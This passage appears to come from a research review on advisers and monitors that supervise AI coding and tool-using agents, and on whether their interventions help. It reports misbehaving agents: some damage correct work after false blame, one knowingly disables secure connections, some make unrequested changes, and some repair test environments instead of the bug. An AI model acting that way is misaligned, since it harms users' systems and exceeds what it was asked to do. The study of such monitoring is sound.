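A reviewer can also gather new evidence. In *ADAPRA* (Naik, Chari and colleagues, 2026), an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model entered data-science competitions from Kaggle. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reviewed its work every 10 turns on easier competitions, every 20 on harder ones, and whenever the agent tried to finish. The reviewer could read the agent's files but not change them, and it wrote and ran its own checks in a separate workspace. It started with 19 criteria drawn from the agent's better and worse past attempts, and it could add others for a particular competition. The agent saw only the relevant criteria it was probably failing, each with a suggested fix.

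In one competition, the agent had to sort voice clips into 12 commands. A wrong file path made every test clip load as silence, so the agent labelled all 158,538 clips "unknown". Nothing in its trajectory indicated an error. The reviewer examined the predictions, found identical probabilities for every clip, and traced the problem to the path.

The headline gains of 24.5 and 14.8 percentile points include the effect of new software that keeps the agent's files from one attempt to the next. The table separates this effect from the adviser's, using the average leaderboard percentile of the best of five attempts.

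| | Easier competitions | Harder competitions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier software, no reviewer | 44.5 | 21.3 |
| New software, no reviewer | 60.8 | 25.5 |
| New software, DataPRM as reviewer | 54.6 | 23.1 |
| New software, Claude reviewing by reading only | 63.0 | 31.8 |
| New software, Claude reviewing with code | 69.0 | 36.1 |

The reviewer itself therefore added 8.2 and 10.6 points. The average across attempts also rose, from 51.3 to 61.0 and from 26.2 to 32.1, which matters because someone deploying the agent would not know which of five attempts was best without Kaggle's hidden scores.

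Running code accounts for 6.0 of the 8.2 points on the easier competitions and 4.3 of the 10.6 on the harder ones, though the 4.3 points could be due to chance (p = 0.077). Reading alone still helped, so access to new evidence explains only part of the benefit.

The agent did worse with DataPRM, a reviewer with 4 billion parameters, than with no reviewer, even though DataPRM also runs code. DataPRM marks each step as correct, slightly flawed or fatally wrong and does not use the 19 criteria, so its poor result may be due to its method as much as to its size.

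### Small advisers trained for a frozen agent

Training an adviser does not require access to the agent's weights. In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small open Qwen models as advisers, including one with 7 billion parameters. The adviser writes several pieces of advice for the same task, the frozen agent attempts the task with each, and a program scores the results. Training then makes the adviser more likely to write advice like the high-scoring pieces.

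On a tax-filing benchmark, the agent first tried each problem alone, then revised its answer after reading the advice. GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% without an adviser, 52.0% with an untrained one and 76.8% with a trained one. The same trained adviser, without further training, raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test set had only 25 problems, so the size of these gains is very uncertain.

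The goal of one coding experiment was for the agent to take fewer steps without solving fewer tasks. Without advice, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 61.2% of 49 issues in an average of 19.1 steps. With advice every five steps from an untrained adviser, it needed only 13.7 steps but solved 52.6%. With the trained adviser, it needed 14.4 steps and again solved 61.2%. The adviser had learned, among other things, to recommend searching for text in files rather than listing directories. With the same trained adviser, Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 31.7 steps to 26.3, a cut of 17%. The abstract gives a 24.6% cut for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

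Transferred advice helps less when the agent already has most of the knowledge the adviser gained in training. In translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, the trained adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8.

This training signal scores the whole task, so it doesn't show which piece of advice mattered. *ADVISD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that searches for flights reliably but guesses the passenger's identification number when it books. After a failed booking, a reviewer might suggest better advice for both steps, but only the advice about the number would change the result.

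Their method, AdviSD, keeps reinforcement learning on final results and adds training on selected corrections. After an imperfect run, a separate model flags up to five decisions where the adviser should have acted differently. A copy of the adviser reads this feedback, and the adviser learns to imitate the copy without seeing the feedback. To choose which corrections to learn from, AdviSD takes the agent's recorded response, a sequence of T tokens y, and calculates how much the original advice changed the adviser's prediction of it:

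$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid \text{history, advice}) - \log P(y_t \mid \text{history})\Big]$$

The history includes the earlier tokens of the response. If c is close to zero, the advice probably made little difference to what the agent did, and AdviSD discards the correction. The threshold is the value of c that advice from unrelated tasks exceeds only 5% of the time. When the adviser should have given advice but didn't, there is nothing to compare, so AdviSD keeps the correction automatically.

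Agrawal and colleagues trained advisers with 8 billion parameters for two frozen agents and tested them on BFCL-v3, a benchmark of tool use over several turns. With the advisers, Gemini 3.7 Flash improved from 57.8% to 67.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 54.9% to 63.1%. Advisers trained with reinforcement learning alone brought the agents to 61.4% and 58.9%, respectively. Choosing the same number of corrections at random gave 62.9% and 60.6%, so the rule for selecting corrections contributes to the improvement.

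The advisers also helped on four other benchmarks without retraining, but the gains were smaller, averaging 2.7 points for Gemini and 3.6 for Claude. An adviser trained with one of these agents could help the other, but not as much as an adviser trained for that second agent.

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* trains the adviser on worked examples instead of using reinforcement learning. The frozen agent attempts each training task under several strategies, and a grader records which did best. A teacher model that can see the correct answers and the agent's runs then picks the most useful advice from fixed lists drawn from an analysis of the agent's past failures. The adviser learns to predict that advice from the task alone. In deployment, it writes its advice only once, before the agent starts, so it can prevent expected mistakes but cannot respond to new ones.

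An adviser with 8 billion parameters raised the score of a company's financial research agent from 52.9% to 56.6% on a public benchmark of 220 questions. The remaining experiments used a frozen Qwen3 agent with 4 billion parameters, about the size a deployer might run locally. Its accuracy at writing database queries rose from 40.0% to 43.1%, and its coverage of the required points in expert reports rose from 49.7% to 54.5%. On WebShop, a simulated online store, it made a fully correct purchase in 23.2% of attempts, up from 3.8%. All these results come from one run per condition, and the paper did not measure transfer to other agents.

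On WebShop, the agent lost points mostly by failing to select an option, such as a size or color, stated in the customer's request. Telling it which buttons to click raised its success rate to 19.4%, which accounted for about four-fifths of the total improvement. A simple text-matching rule can extract those options from every request, so a deployer could get most of this benefit without an adviser model. For database queries, the useful facts were the names of tables and columns, which the adviser, like the agent, could not see and had to infer. The adviser achieved about 27% of the gain that came from giving the agent the best strategy for each question.

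In *rSIM*, Chen, Li and Niu give the adviser an even narrower job. A small planner reads the main model's reasoning so far and picks one of nine strategies for the next step, such as reflecting or breaking the problem into parts. A stock prompt for that strategy is then added to the reasoning.

In the paper's best-known result, a main model with 0.5 billion parameters matched one with 14 billion on mathematics problems. The researchers trained that main model together with its planner, so the result is not evidence about frozen models. They also tested a frozen Llama with 70 billion parameters. A planner with 1 billion parameters raised its accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 77.0% to 83.2%, and one with 3 billion raised it to 86.3%. The appendix also describes fine-tuning the main model to separate its reasoning steps, which a deployer who cannot change the model's weights could not do.

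Joint training matters even more in the results for small Llama models. The accuracy of a main model with 1 billion parameters rose from 30.6% to 57% with a planner of the same size. When the small model stayed frozen and a 70-billion-parameter model chose the strategies, accuracy reached only 33.3%. The paper's text describes the 57% result as needing no further training, but its table marks only the 70-billion-parameter runs that way.

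### Whether the adviser must be stronger than the agent

Liu and colleagues claim that an adviser must be more capable than the agent to be useful, but they did not test this, because every adviser in their study was more capable. The claim also assumes that an agent uses all its ability, which the self-correction experiments give good reason to doubt.

An adviser only as strong as the agent can help, but not reliably. When Agrawal and colleagues had each agent's own model advise it, Claude improved by 5.5 points on BFCL-v3 and Gemini by 1.4. On the four other benchmarks, Claude's average rose by 0.4 points and Gemini's fell by 0.4. In other studies, Llama 70B rose from 77% to 84% on MATH when an untrained copy chose its strategies, and Opus 4.6 gained from its own reminders. Where advice did help, part of the gain may have come from the extra computation, as in the battery experiment.

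Weaker advisers usually need training before they help, as a comparison of similar small advisers before and after training shows.

| Test and agent | Alone | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, GPT-4.1 mini (Asawa and colleagues) | 64.8% | 52.0% | 76.8% |
| BFCL-v3, Gemini 3.7 Flash (Agrawal and colleagues) | 57.8% | 56.1% | 67.8% |
| BFCL-v3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Agrawal and colleagues) | 54.9% | 54.2% | 63.1% |
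| MATH, Llama 70B, 3-billion planner (Chen and colleagues) | 77.0% | 79.1% | 86.3% |
| FinanceBench, Llama 70B, 3-billion planner (Chen and colleagues) | 48.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% |

The losses on BFCL-v3 are small enough to be due to chance, but the loss on taxes is large. According to The Decoder, an untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model also made a much larger agent worse when it served as Meta's memory agent. Training on examples removed the loss, and reinforcement learning then improved the model's decisions about when to intervene.

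Task-specific training is the best explanation for the disagreement, because in these comparisons the adviser stays small and training accounts for the difference in results. The larger gains on familiar benchmarks suggest that advisers learn much about particular tasks as well as a general skill of advising. A model that is weaker than the agent overall can still be better at predicting the agent's mistakes on a certain kind of task. Caddie, the critic that began as a copy of its 4-billion-parameter agent, fits this explanation.

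Extra information explains some of the remaining difference. It clearly helped the reviewer that ran code, and the lack of it limited the adviser for database queries. But it is not always necessary, since the WebShop options were already in the customer's request and the agent failed to act on them. Training can also supply information. In another experiment by Asawa and colleagues, advisers learned users' unstated preferences from scores alone, which the agent could not have inferred however capable it was.

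An untrained adviser can do harm even when its job is narrow. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model did so although it only had to keep notes and write reminders. An untrained 3-billion-parameter planner had an even narrower job, choosing among nine strategies, but it lowered the MATH scores of two frozen Llama models, from 30.6% to 27.4% (1 billion parameters) and from 48.0% to 46.4% (3 billion). Restricting the job may make an adviser easier to train or limit the damage from bad advice, but none of these studies compared a narrow and a broad job for the same trained adviser.

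The claim by Liu and colleagues is therefore too strong as a general rule, but it is sensible guidance for someone who cannot train an adviser, since it is safer for them to use one at least as capable as the agent.

### What the gains leave open for a small local model

In most of these experiments, a small model advised a large agent, often one accessed over a network. Someone deploying a small local agent has the opposite arrangement. A large agent may be able to recognize and ignore bad advice from a small adviser. The 4-billion-parameter agent that wrote database queries was worse at this. When advice hurt its results, it had usually applied a suggestion where it did not fit.

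The transfer results don't fill this gap. Asawa and colleagues mainly moved advisers from cheap hosted agents to stronger ones, and Agrawal and colleagues moved theirs between Gemini and Claude. An adviser that has learned what a large model overlooks may give a small model instructions that are too general or assume skills that model lacks, so someone who downloads a trained adviser would have to test it with their own agent.

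The number of scored tasks needed to train a new adviser varies widely. The tax adviser had 75 training problems, while the WebShop adviser had more than 6,000 examples. The adviser trained on 450 documents across six kinds of expert report learned to pick suitable suggestions but sometimes chose a strategy meant for a different kind of report. A person who uses a local agent for varied private work may have no scored examples.

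An adviser with 8 billion parameters takes twice as much memory as an agent with 4 billion, and a device with room for both could run a larger agent instead. Most of the experiments keep the agent fixed and test whether an adviser improves it, so they don't show whether an adviser or a larger agent is the better use of the memory.

Chen and colleagues come closest to that comparison. They report that a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, given a trained planner but no further training of its own, consistently beat 7-billion-parameter models on several sets of reasoning and coding problems. If this holds up, a device owner could save much memory. But the effect is far larger than the 2.7 points that a frozen 1-billion-parameter Llama gained when a 70-billion-parameter model chose its strategies, which may be because the planner was trained and the model family was different. The problems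 involved no tools, so the main model never had to recover from a failed command or keep track of files it had changed.

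## Experiments in which a monitor made the agent worse

A monitor that only predicts failure is easier to build than one that gives good advice, so it appeals to a deployer with few resources. Vasudev and colleagues added such a monitor to three agents and tested them on three benchmarks. The monitor never helped on two of the benchmarks, and one agent lost more than 25 percentage points.

### An accurate critic that lowered success rates

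The critic, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, estimates at each step how likely the run is to fail. On tasks outside its training data, its AUROC was 0.936, meaning it ranked failing steps above successful ones about 94% of the time. The 1,372 test steps came from only 21 tasks, so this score is less certain than it would be with 1,372 independent steps.

When the estimated risk passed 60%, the system either rolled back the agent's latest action or let it go ahead and appended a warning that it might lead to failure. Each run allowed at most 15 actions and three interventions. The researchers tried both methods with the critic's raw estimates and with estimates calibrated to match observed failure rates more closely.

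The agents were Qwen 3 8B and two larger models, GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1. They attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, 202 household tasks from ALFWorld, and 30 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that search the web and use tools. The table shows average success over two or three repetitions.

| Benchmark | Agent | Alone | Best of four monitored versions | Worst of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
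| HotPotQA | Qwen 3 8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen 3 8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen 3 8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

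MiniMax's losses are far too large to be due to chance. The other losses are less certain, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more on HotPotQA and 12 or more on GAIA. Still, none of the 16 monitored results for Qwen and GLM on these two benchmarks was better than the result for the agent alone.

The monitor's only notable success, a gain of 2.8 points for Qwen on ALFWorld (about six of 202 tasks), is doubtful. The published p-value of 0.014 is one-sided and apparently not corrected for testing four versions. The correction the paper describes would raise it to 0.056. Vasudev and colleagues treat the gain only as evidence of the effect's direction. They also write that no intervention lowered performance on ALFWorld, but three of the twelve monitored averages are slightly below the unmonitored agent's.

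### Where the losses came from

A critic can rank steps well and still interrupt too often. In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs with Qwen, the critic intervened three or more times in 78. Qwen failed only 42 of those questions on its own, so at least 36 of the 58 questions it could answer alone drew three or more interventions. Changing the threshold did not solve the problem, as Qwen scored between 43% and 54% at six settings from 0.4 to 0.9, compared with 57% without the monitor. A larger critic did not solve it either, since the best version with 14 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.927.

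To test whether the critic's timing mattered, the researchers also intervened at random steps, at the same rate as the critic. Qwen scored 49% with random interventions and 51% with the critic's, a difference of two questions in 100. They conclude that most of the harm comes from intervening at all. However, Qwen scored 54.7% with the same critic setting in the main results, and by that figure the critic's timing looks somewhat better than random.

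Vasudev and colleagues attribute the harm to interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already has the right answer. For example, Qwen had the right answer at once when asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. After the critic intervened, Qwen started searching, which triggered another intervention, and the run ended after 18 steps without an answer.

The evidence offered is that in every spoiled run, the agent working alone had succeeded within its first two steps. This shows which tasks suffered, but not which intervention caused the harm. If early interventions caused all of it, delaying them until after step 5 should have removed it. Qwen still scored only 53% under that rule, although the four-point gap could be chance.

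The monitor seems to have caused MiniMax's collapse on HotPotQA mainly by stopping it from finishing, not by making its answers worse. Repeated interventions used up MiniMax's steps, which raised the share of runs that ended without an answer from 3.3% to 46.1%. Among the runs that produced an answer, about 69% were right, compared with 66% when MiniMax worked alone, although the runs that finished may have been the easier ones.

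The number of interventions doesn't explain why the agents reacted so differently. With the raw estimates, GLM received 2.5 interventions per question and lost no points under rollback, while MiniMax received 2.8 and lost 26 points.

Even if the system had predicted failures perfectly and used rollback only in HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by only 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running each question twice and always picking the better result would have added 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points, respectively.

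That comparison shows how many failures a plain rerun repairs by luck. Rollback rescued fewer failing runs than an unaided second attempt did: about 18% versus 26% for Qwen, 16% versus 23% for GLM, and 11% versus 31% for MiniMax. The low ceiling is specific to these interventions. Qwen fails 43% of the questions, so advice that rescued half of its failures would raise the ceiling to 21.5 points.

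### Alarms and specific advice

The main objection to generalizing from this study is that the critic's warning only prompted the agent to reconsider, without identifying an error or suggesting a fix. The results are therefore stronger evidence against this kind of warning than against specific guidance.

The experiment also tested a richer message, which the agent's own model wrote after seeing the task, the trajectory and the flagged action. Qwen's score with appended messages rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% it scored alone, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. But in the template printed in the paper, the message again contained only instructions to stop, think harder and try a different approach. No version of the experiment gave the agent a specific correction from a better-informed source.

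Another check compared the appended warning with a silent version. As the paper describes it, the silent version changes neither the action nor the agent's context, so the agent should score the same as it does alone. Qwen scored 52% with the silent version, five points lower than it did alone. Chance alone may therefore produce differences as large as most of Qwen's reported losses.

*Feedback Friction* compares alarms and guidance more directly. For up to ten rounds, models retried the questions they had got wrong. In one condition they learned only that their answer was wrong. In another, GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME competition problems and 96.5% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. These scores were 26.7 and 10.6 points higher than without explanations.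 A real adviser doesn't have the answer, so its advantage over an alarm would probably be smaller.

Training can also reward a critic for giving useful advice instead of accurate predictions. Vasudev and colleagues rewarded their critic for predicting failure, whereas Polezhaev and colleagues rewarded theirs when the agent succeeded after reading its advice, so advice that distracted the agent lowered the reward. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* reports that specific instructions worked better than general guidance for small agents, but its financial research agent, built on a large model, was an exception.

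False alarms that name no remedy can do more than waste steps. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, tested 14 recent models on 365 tasks in which a message blamed the agent's correct work for a later problem. The message named no remedy, and the agent could not access the facts that would refute the accusation. The right response was to keep the work and ask for evidence.

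The worst model, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60% of runs. In one task, a manager blamed the setting that attaches a security certificate to a website. The agent found that it had no replacement certificate and recognized that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Stronger models often damaged their work after finding the evidence that supported it.

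MiniMax-M2.7 is a later model in the same family as the agent whose performance collapsed on HotPotQA. But MiniMax-M2.5, also in that family, improved when LivePlan gave it specific advice from a stronger model. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the type of message matters more than a general weakness in the family.

### Coding runs that advice spoiled

The LivePlan experiments tested two ways to time specific advice. The periodic design consulted a stronger model every five steps, and the full system did so when fixed rules detected trouble. Liu and colleagues counted how many SWE-bench Pro runs each design rescued and how many it spoiled, compared with the agent alone. The estimates of r and d below assume 264 tasks per agent. They are slightly low because the counts leave out runs in which the system never intervened.

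| Agent | When advice came | Rescued | Spoiled | r | d | Break-even failure rate | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Every five steps | 35 | 16 | 17% | 28% | 62% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | When rules fired | 33 | 2 | 16% | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Every five steps | 42 | 11 | 18% | 31% | 63% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | When rules fired | 38 | 2 | 17% | 6% | 26% | 87% |
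| MiniMax-M2.5 | Every five steps | 22 | 17 | 18% | 12% | 41% | 48% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | When rules fired | 21 | 7 | 17% | 5% | 23% | 48% |

The two designs rescued almost the same number of runs, so nearly all the difference between them comes from d. Both helped these agents, which fail often. If each design kept its r and d, periodic advice would harm an agent that fails 35% of the time, while advice triggered by rules would still help it.

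For comparison, the single set of Qwen runs on HotPotQA had 7 rescued questions and 11 spoiled ones. That gives an r of 17%, a d of 19% and a break-even failure rate of 53%, well above Qwen's actual rate of 42%. The same estimate can't be made for MiniMax-M2.1, because its published totals of 61 rescued and 62 spoiled runs would leave its success rate almost unchanged, but the reported rate fell by a large amount.

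The coding results are also hard to interpret because an agent's success varies by chance from run to run. If the published success rates come from one of each agent's two unaided runs, then the other run failed on about 13 to 16 of the tasks that the first had solved. With periodic advice, agents failed on 11 to 17 tasks they had solved unaided, so the advice may have caused no more failures than an unaided rerun would. With the full system, they failed on far fewer such tasks than in an unaided rerun, presumably because its advice also rescued runs that would have failed by chance.

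The rules alone do not explain that protection. A version with the same rules but only stock messages spoiled 16, 13 and 15 runs, about as many as periodic advice. It also rescued 25, 28 and 15 runs, fewer than the full system did. The stock messages offered some general options but did not address the particular bug, so they were closer to alarms than the adviser's messages were. The combination of specific advice and rules for when to give it kept losses low.

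One case shows how advising an agent on a fixed schedule can go wrong. The agent, DeepSeek-V3, was working on Open Library, an online library catalog. At step 5, the adviser told it to keep looking for the faulty file. At step 10, the agent opened the exact place where the bug was, but the adviser wrongly concluded that it had not yet found the bug and told it to keep exploring. The agent obeyed for five more steps. The adviser suggested a repair after step 15, but the agent had already decided to finish and submitted its work without fixing the bug.

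The plan described earlier that sent an agent to a nonexistent file came from a different system, SAGE. SAGE reviews a finished run and writes a new plan for a second attempt. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote that plan for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had already fixed the issue without it.

SAGE's plans often included exact line numbers and code snippets, many of which were wrong. The plans lowered DeepSeek's success rate from 21.8% to 18.8% and MiniMax's from 52.5% to 50.4%, but raised Gemini's from 13.2% to 18.2%. Specific advice is therefore safer than an alarm only if the advice is correct.

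Liu and colleagues also found less obvious ways that advice spoiled runs. Some advice led the agent to repair its test environment instead of fixing the bug. In other cases, the agent working alone had succeeded with little or no investigation, by luck or perhaps from memory, and advice to follow a proper procedure confused it.

### Obeying wrong advice and dropping right advice

Capable agents follow bad advice too. *XYEval* added a plausible but wrong suggestion to tasks from six benchmarks and tested five recent models. The suggestions were phrased as opinions, so the agents were free to ignore them, but scores fell in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 90.0% to 75.5% and GPT-5.5 from 80.5% to 64.0%. The largest relative fall was Gemini 3.1 Pro's on command-line tasks, from 67.4% to 36.0%. A standing instruction to watch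 for misleading suggestions only partly helped.

These figures probably overstate the danger from an honest monitor. For most of the benchmarks, a model that could see the correct solution wrote the suggestions to steer the agent toward a wrong target. A monitor's mistakes are accidental, and some are harmless. The agent also received the suggestions as messages from the user, whom it has good reason to trust. A deployer could label a monitor's messages as fallible, but the standing instruction had only a limited effect, which suggests that a label would not be enough.

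Agents also abandon good advice. Liu and colleagues compared the advice in LivePlan's spoiled runs with the developers' fixes and concluded that in nearly every case the advice was correct and the agent failed to carry it out. In one run, MiniMax-M2.5 had spent a long time reading code when the adviser intervened at step 14 and correctly named all five parts of the fix. The agent made some of the changes, later decided that one of them was a mistake, undid it at step 56 and submitted an incomplete fix.

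Without the monitor, the same agent kept reading until step 24 and then wrote a successful fix. The monitor's advice to start editing may have been right but too early, because the agent did not yet have enough context to understand why each change was necessary.

*Feedback Friction* measured how often models fail to use good feedback. After ten rounds of feedback, o4-mini classified the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made. It attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude not applying clear, accurate feedback, depending on the benchmark and whether Claude used extended thinking. It attributed most of the rest to poor feedback. Human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample of these labels.

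The researchers could not find the cause. Models were no more resistant to feedback when they were confident, when the subject was familiar or when the problem needed more steps, and different models got stuck on different questions. Discarding answers that a model had already tried narrowed the gap but did not close it. The experiments tested 2025 models on answering questions, so recent agents may do better. The percentages describe only the problems that remained unsolved, not all the feedback the models received.

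*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports more favorable results. Models had to improve flawed responses, with or without a user's comment on what was wrong. On real examples, comments raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The small model had more room to improve and gained more percentage points, but its gain equaled only about 36% of the problems it could not solve alone, compared with about 63% for the large model.

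There is less evidence from agents. In *Collective Reasoning, Single-Writer Execution* (2026), specialist models review an agent's plan, and the agent alone decides what to do. The agent changed its planned next action in three of the 12 rounds when the specialists recommended something different, and in 30 of the 75 rounds when they confirmed the plan. These results show no sign that the advice had an effect, but 12 rounds are too few to rule one out. *TellOnce* (2026) reports that coding agents may repeat behavior that a user has already corrected, even when the correction is available to them.

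Acting on advice does not guarantee that an agent recovers from an error. *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?* (2026) lists four conditions for recovery: the agent has to see the error, act on it, make a repair that works, and still end with a correct result. Some errors are much easier to recover from than others. On SQuAD, a reading test, 98.7% of the recoveries by a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model were repairs to answers that broke the required format. Ordinary software can detect such errors and report exactly what is wrong, so a deployer with a small model could start by using it to check formats.

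### Remedies

Vasudev and colleagues recommend piloting 50 to 100 tasks with and without the monitor before deployment. Such a pilot would have revealed MiniMax's collapse. It would not have shown whether the monitor helped or hurt Qwen, because the monitor spoiled 11 questions and rescued seven, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time.

A pilot is least informative for an agent that usually succeeds, which is also the agent a monitor can harm most. Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks, and the monitor turns none of those successes into failures. The true disruption rate could still be around 3%. At that rate, the monitor would help only if it recovered more than 27% of failures, and the pilot has only ten failures from which to estimate the recovery rate. A small pilot can therefore rule out a disastrous monitor but can't confirm a slightly helpful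 one. Running the agent alone a second time would also show how many outcomes change by chance.

The researchers also advise against intervening in the first two steps. This makes sense when an agent can finish at once, as it often can on HotPotQA, but it can do harm on other tasks. On ALFWorld, delaying interventions until after step 5 lowered Qwen's success rate from 7.9% to 4.3% with rollback and from 8.6% to 5.8% with warnings, which eliminated the benefit of intervening. In all 244 coding runs that LivePlan rescued, the first intervention came in the first third of the run. A better rule might protect a finished answer at any step and let the monitor intervene early on long tasks.

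Liu and colleagues' preferred remedy is to separate the monitor from the adviser, because a model asked to find problems tends to find them. Their results are consistent with this idea but do not isolate its effect. The periodic and rule-based designs differ in how often they intervene as well as in who judges, and the stock-message version spoiled many runs even though it also has a separate judge. A fairer test would explicitly allow the periodic adviser to say nothing and compare it with the rules at the same number of interventions.

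It makes sense to let a monitor stay silent because agents often recover from errors without help. *When to Intervene?* examined 1,403 errors in desktop and web tasks and found that agents resolved 725 (52%) on their own. The share was 55% on desktop tasks and 33% on web tasks. Recovery typically took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, although it sometimes took dozens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resolved 66% of its desktop errors and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet resolved 46%, so a weaker agent may need help sooner. The study did not include small models.

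It is hard to tell when a monitor should stay silent. The paper trained a predictor, ReCoF, to tell from the last few steps whether an error would last. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 72% of the errors it flagged did last, and it caught 64% of all lasting errors. On a score that averages performance on lasting and self-resolving errors, ReCoF beat asking a language model by 1.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.8 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.3 for Kimi K2.5. The paper did not test whether acting on ReCoF's predictions completes more tasks. A deployer without the data to train a predictor could wait two steps and check again. On desktop tasks, at least a quarter of errors would have resolved themselves by then. Waiting is unsuitable when the next action could do permanent damage, such as deleting files.

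Agents also need a safeguard against changing work that is already correct. Mao and colleagues added a gate to the agent's software that reacted to warning signs during the run, and it reduced the damage from false accusations by 74%. The warning signs came from their benchmark, so anyone deploying an agent would have to find others. A simpler safeguard could require the agent to cite evidence that finished work is wrong before changing it. In their tests, a rule about evidence made agents less likely to accept false blame.

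For question-answering agents, the software could also save the agent's answer before each intervention and return it if the agent runs out of steps. This needs almost no memory and no extra model calls. Nearly half of MiniMax-M2.1's monitored HotPotQA runs ended with no answer, but nobody has tested the safeguard on that model.

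## Monitors observed in everyday use

Everyday work rarely has a known right answer, so whether a monitor helps is harder to measure there than on a benchmark. Meta has nevertheless run a trial on its own developers. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for a coding agent that thousands of people at the company use.

### How Wink works

Nanda and colleagues first read hundreds of runs that developers had marked with a "dislike" and sorted the problems into three groups. In specification drift, the agent ignores an instruction or makes changes that nobody requested. In reasoning problems, the agent gets stuck in a loop, such as making the same call three or more times in a row. In tool-call failures, the agent repeatedly calls tools with wrong arguments or calls tools that do not exist.

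A language model then looked for these problems in about 42,900 trajectories, sampled at random from five weeks of use. It flagged 12,499 of them (29%), some for more than one problem. It flagged failures to follow instructions in 16% of all trajectories, repeated failures to use a tool in 14%, unrequested changes in 7% and loops in 5%. The researchers required only that at least 80% of the model's flags be correct, so up to a fifth may be false alarms. They don't report how many problems it missed.

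A stronger agent still needed a monitor. Claude Opus 4.5 failed to follow instructions less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (13% of runs versus 19%), but it looped more often (3.6% versus 2.2%). Developers may have given the two models different work, which could explain some of the difference.

Wink sends the agent's trajectory to a separate model at fixed intervals, and the agent keeps working without waiting for the reply. After each action, Wink checks whether a verdict has arrived. If the verdict reports a problem, Wink adds guidance to the agent's context as a system reminder, which the developer does not see. In one run, a developer asked for a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent started reading the code changes itself. Wink added a reminder to run the tool in that mode, and the agent did. Liu and colleagues' periodic advice imitates this schedule, but Wink adds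 nothing when it finds no problem.

### What "recovered" means

Nanda and colleagues report how often the agent recovered in 10,554 runs where Wink intervened.

| Problem | Recovered, one intervention | Recovered, several interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning problems | 94.29% of 963 runs | 73.78% of 2,414 runs |
| Tool-call failures | 91.63% of 2,604 runs | 87.92% of 1,531 runs |
| Specification drift | 87.83% of 1,627 runs | 78.52% of 1,415 runs |
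| All | 90.93% of 5,194 runs | 79.07% of 5,360 runs |

Another language model made these judgments after reading the agent's run until the intervention, the guidance, and the next 15 steps. It marked the agent as recovered if the misbehavior had stopped and the work was clearly moving forward. An agent could therefore count as recovered without completing the task, for example if it stopped rereading the calendar file but then edited the wrong function.

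The way the table divides the runs also raises the rate in the first column. An agent that kept misbehaving was likely to trigger a second intervention, which moved its run to the other column. Nanda and colleagues attribute the lower rate there to harder tasks, but this sorting would produce a gap even if all tasks were equally hard. The rate for all runs combined is 84.9%.

The judge also made mistakes. When the researchers checked tens of its verdicts by hand, about 86% of the "recovered" verdicts were correct. At that precision, the true recovery rate after a single intervention would be between 78% and 87%, depending on how many of the "not recovered" verdicts were wrong. The paper calls its estimate of 90.93% conservative because the judge marked doubtful cases as not recovered, but the true rate would be lower than that even if every agent marked "not recovered" had in fact recovered.

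The most serious limitation is that the recovery figure has no comparison group of agents that received no intervention. Many of these agents would have recovered anyway, as agents did from about half their errors in the desktop and web tasks described earlier. False alarms also inflate the figure, because an agent that was never in trouble can easily be counted as recovered.

A separate experiment did have an untreated group of randomly chosen runs, in which the monitor checked the agent every five steps but gave no guidance. The monitor found misbehavior in 18.61% of checks on these runs and in 15.14% of checks on runs that received guidance. This relative reduction of about 19% is a much smaller effect than a recovery rate of 91% suggests.

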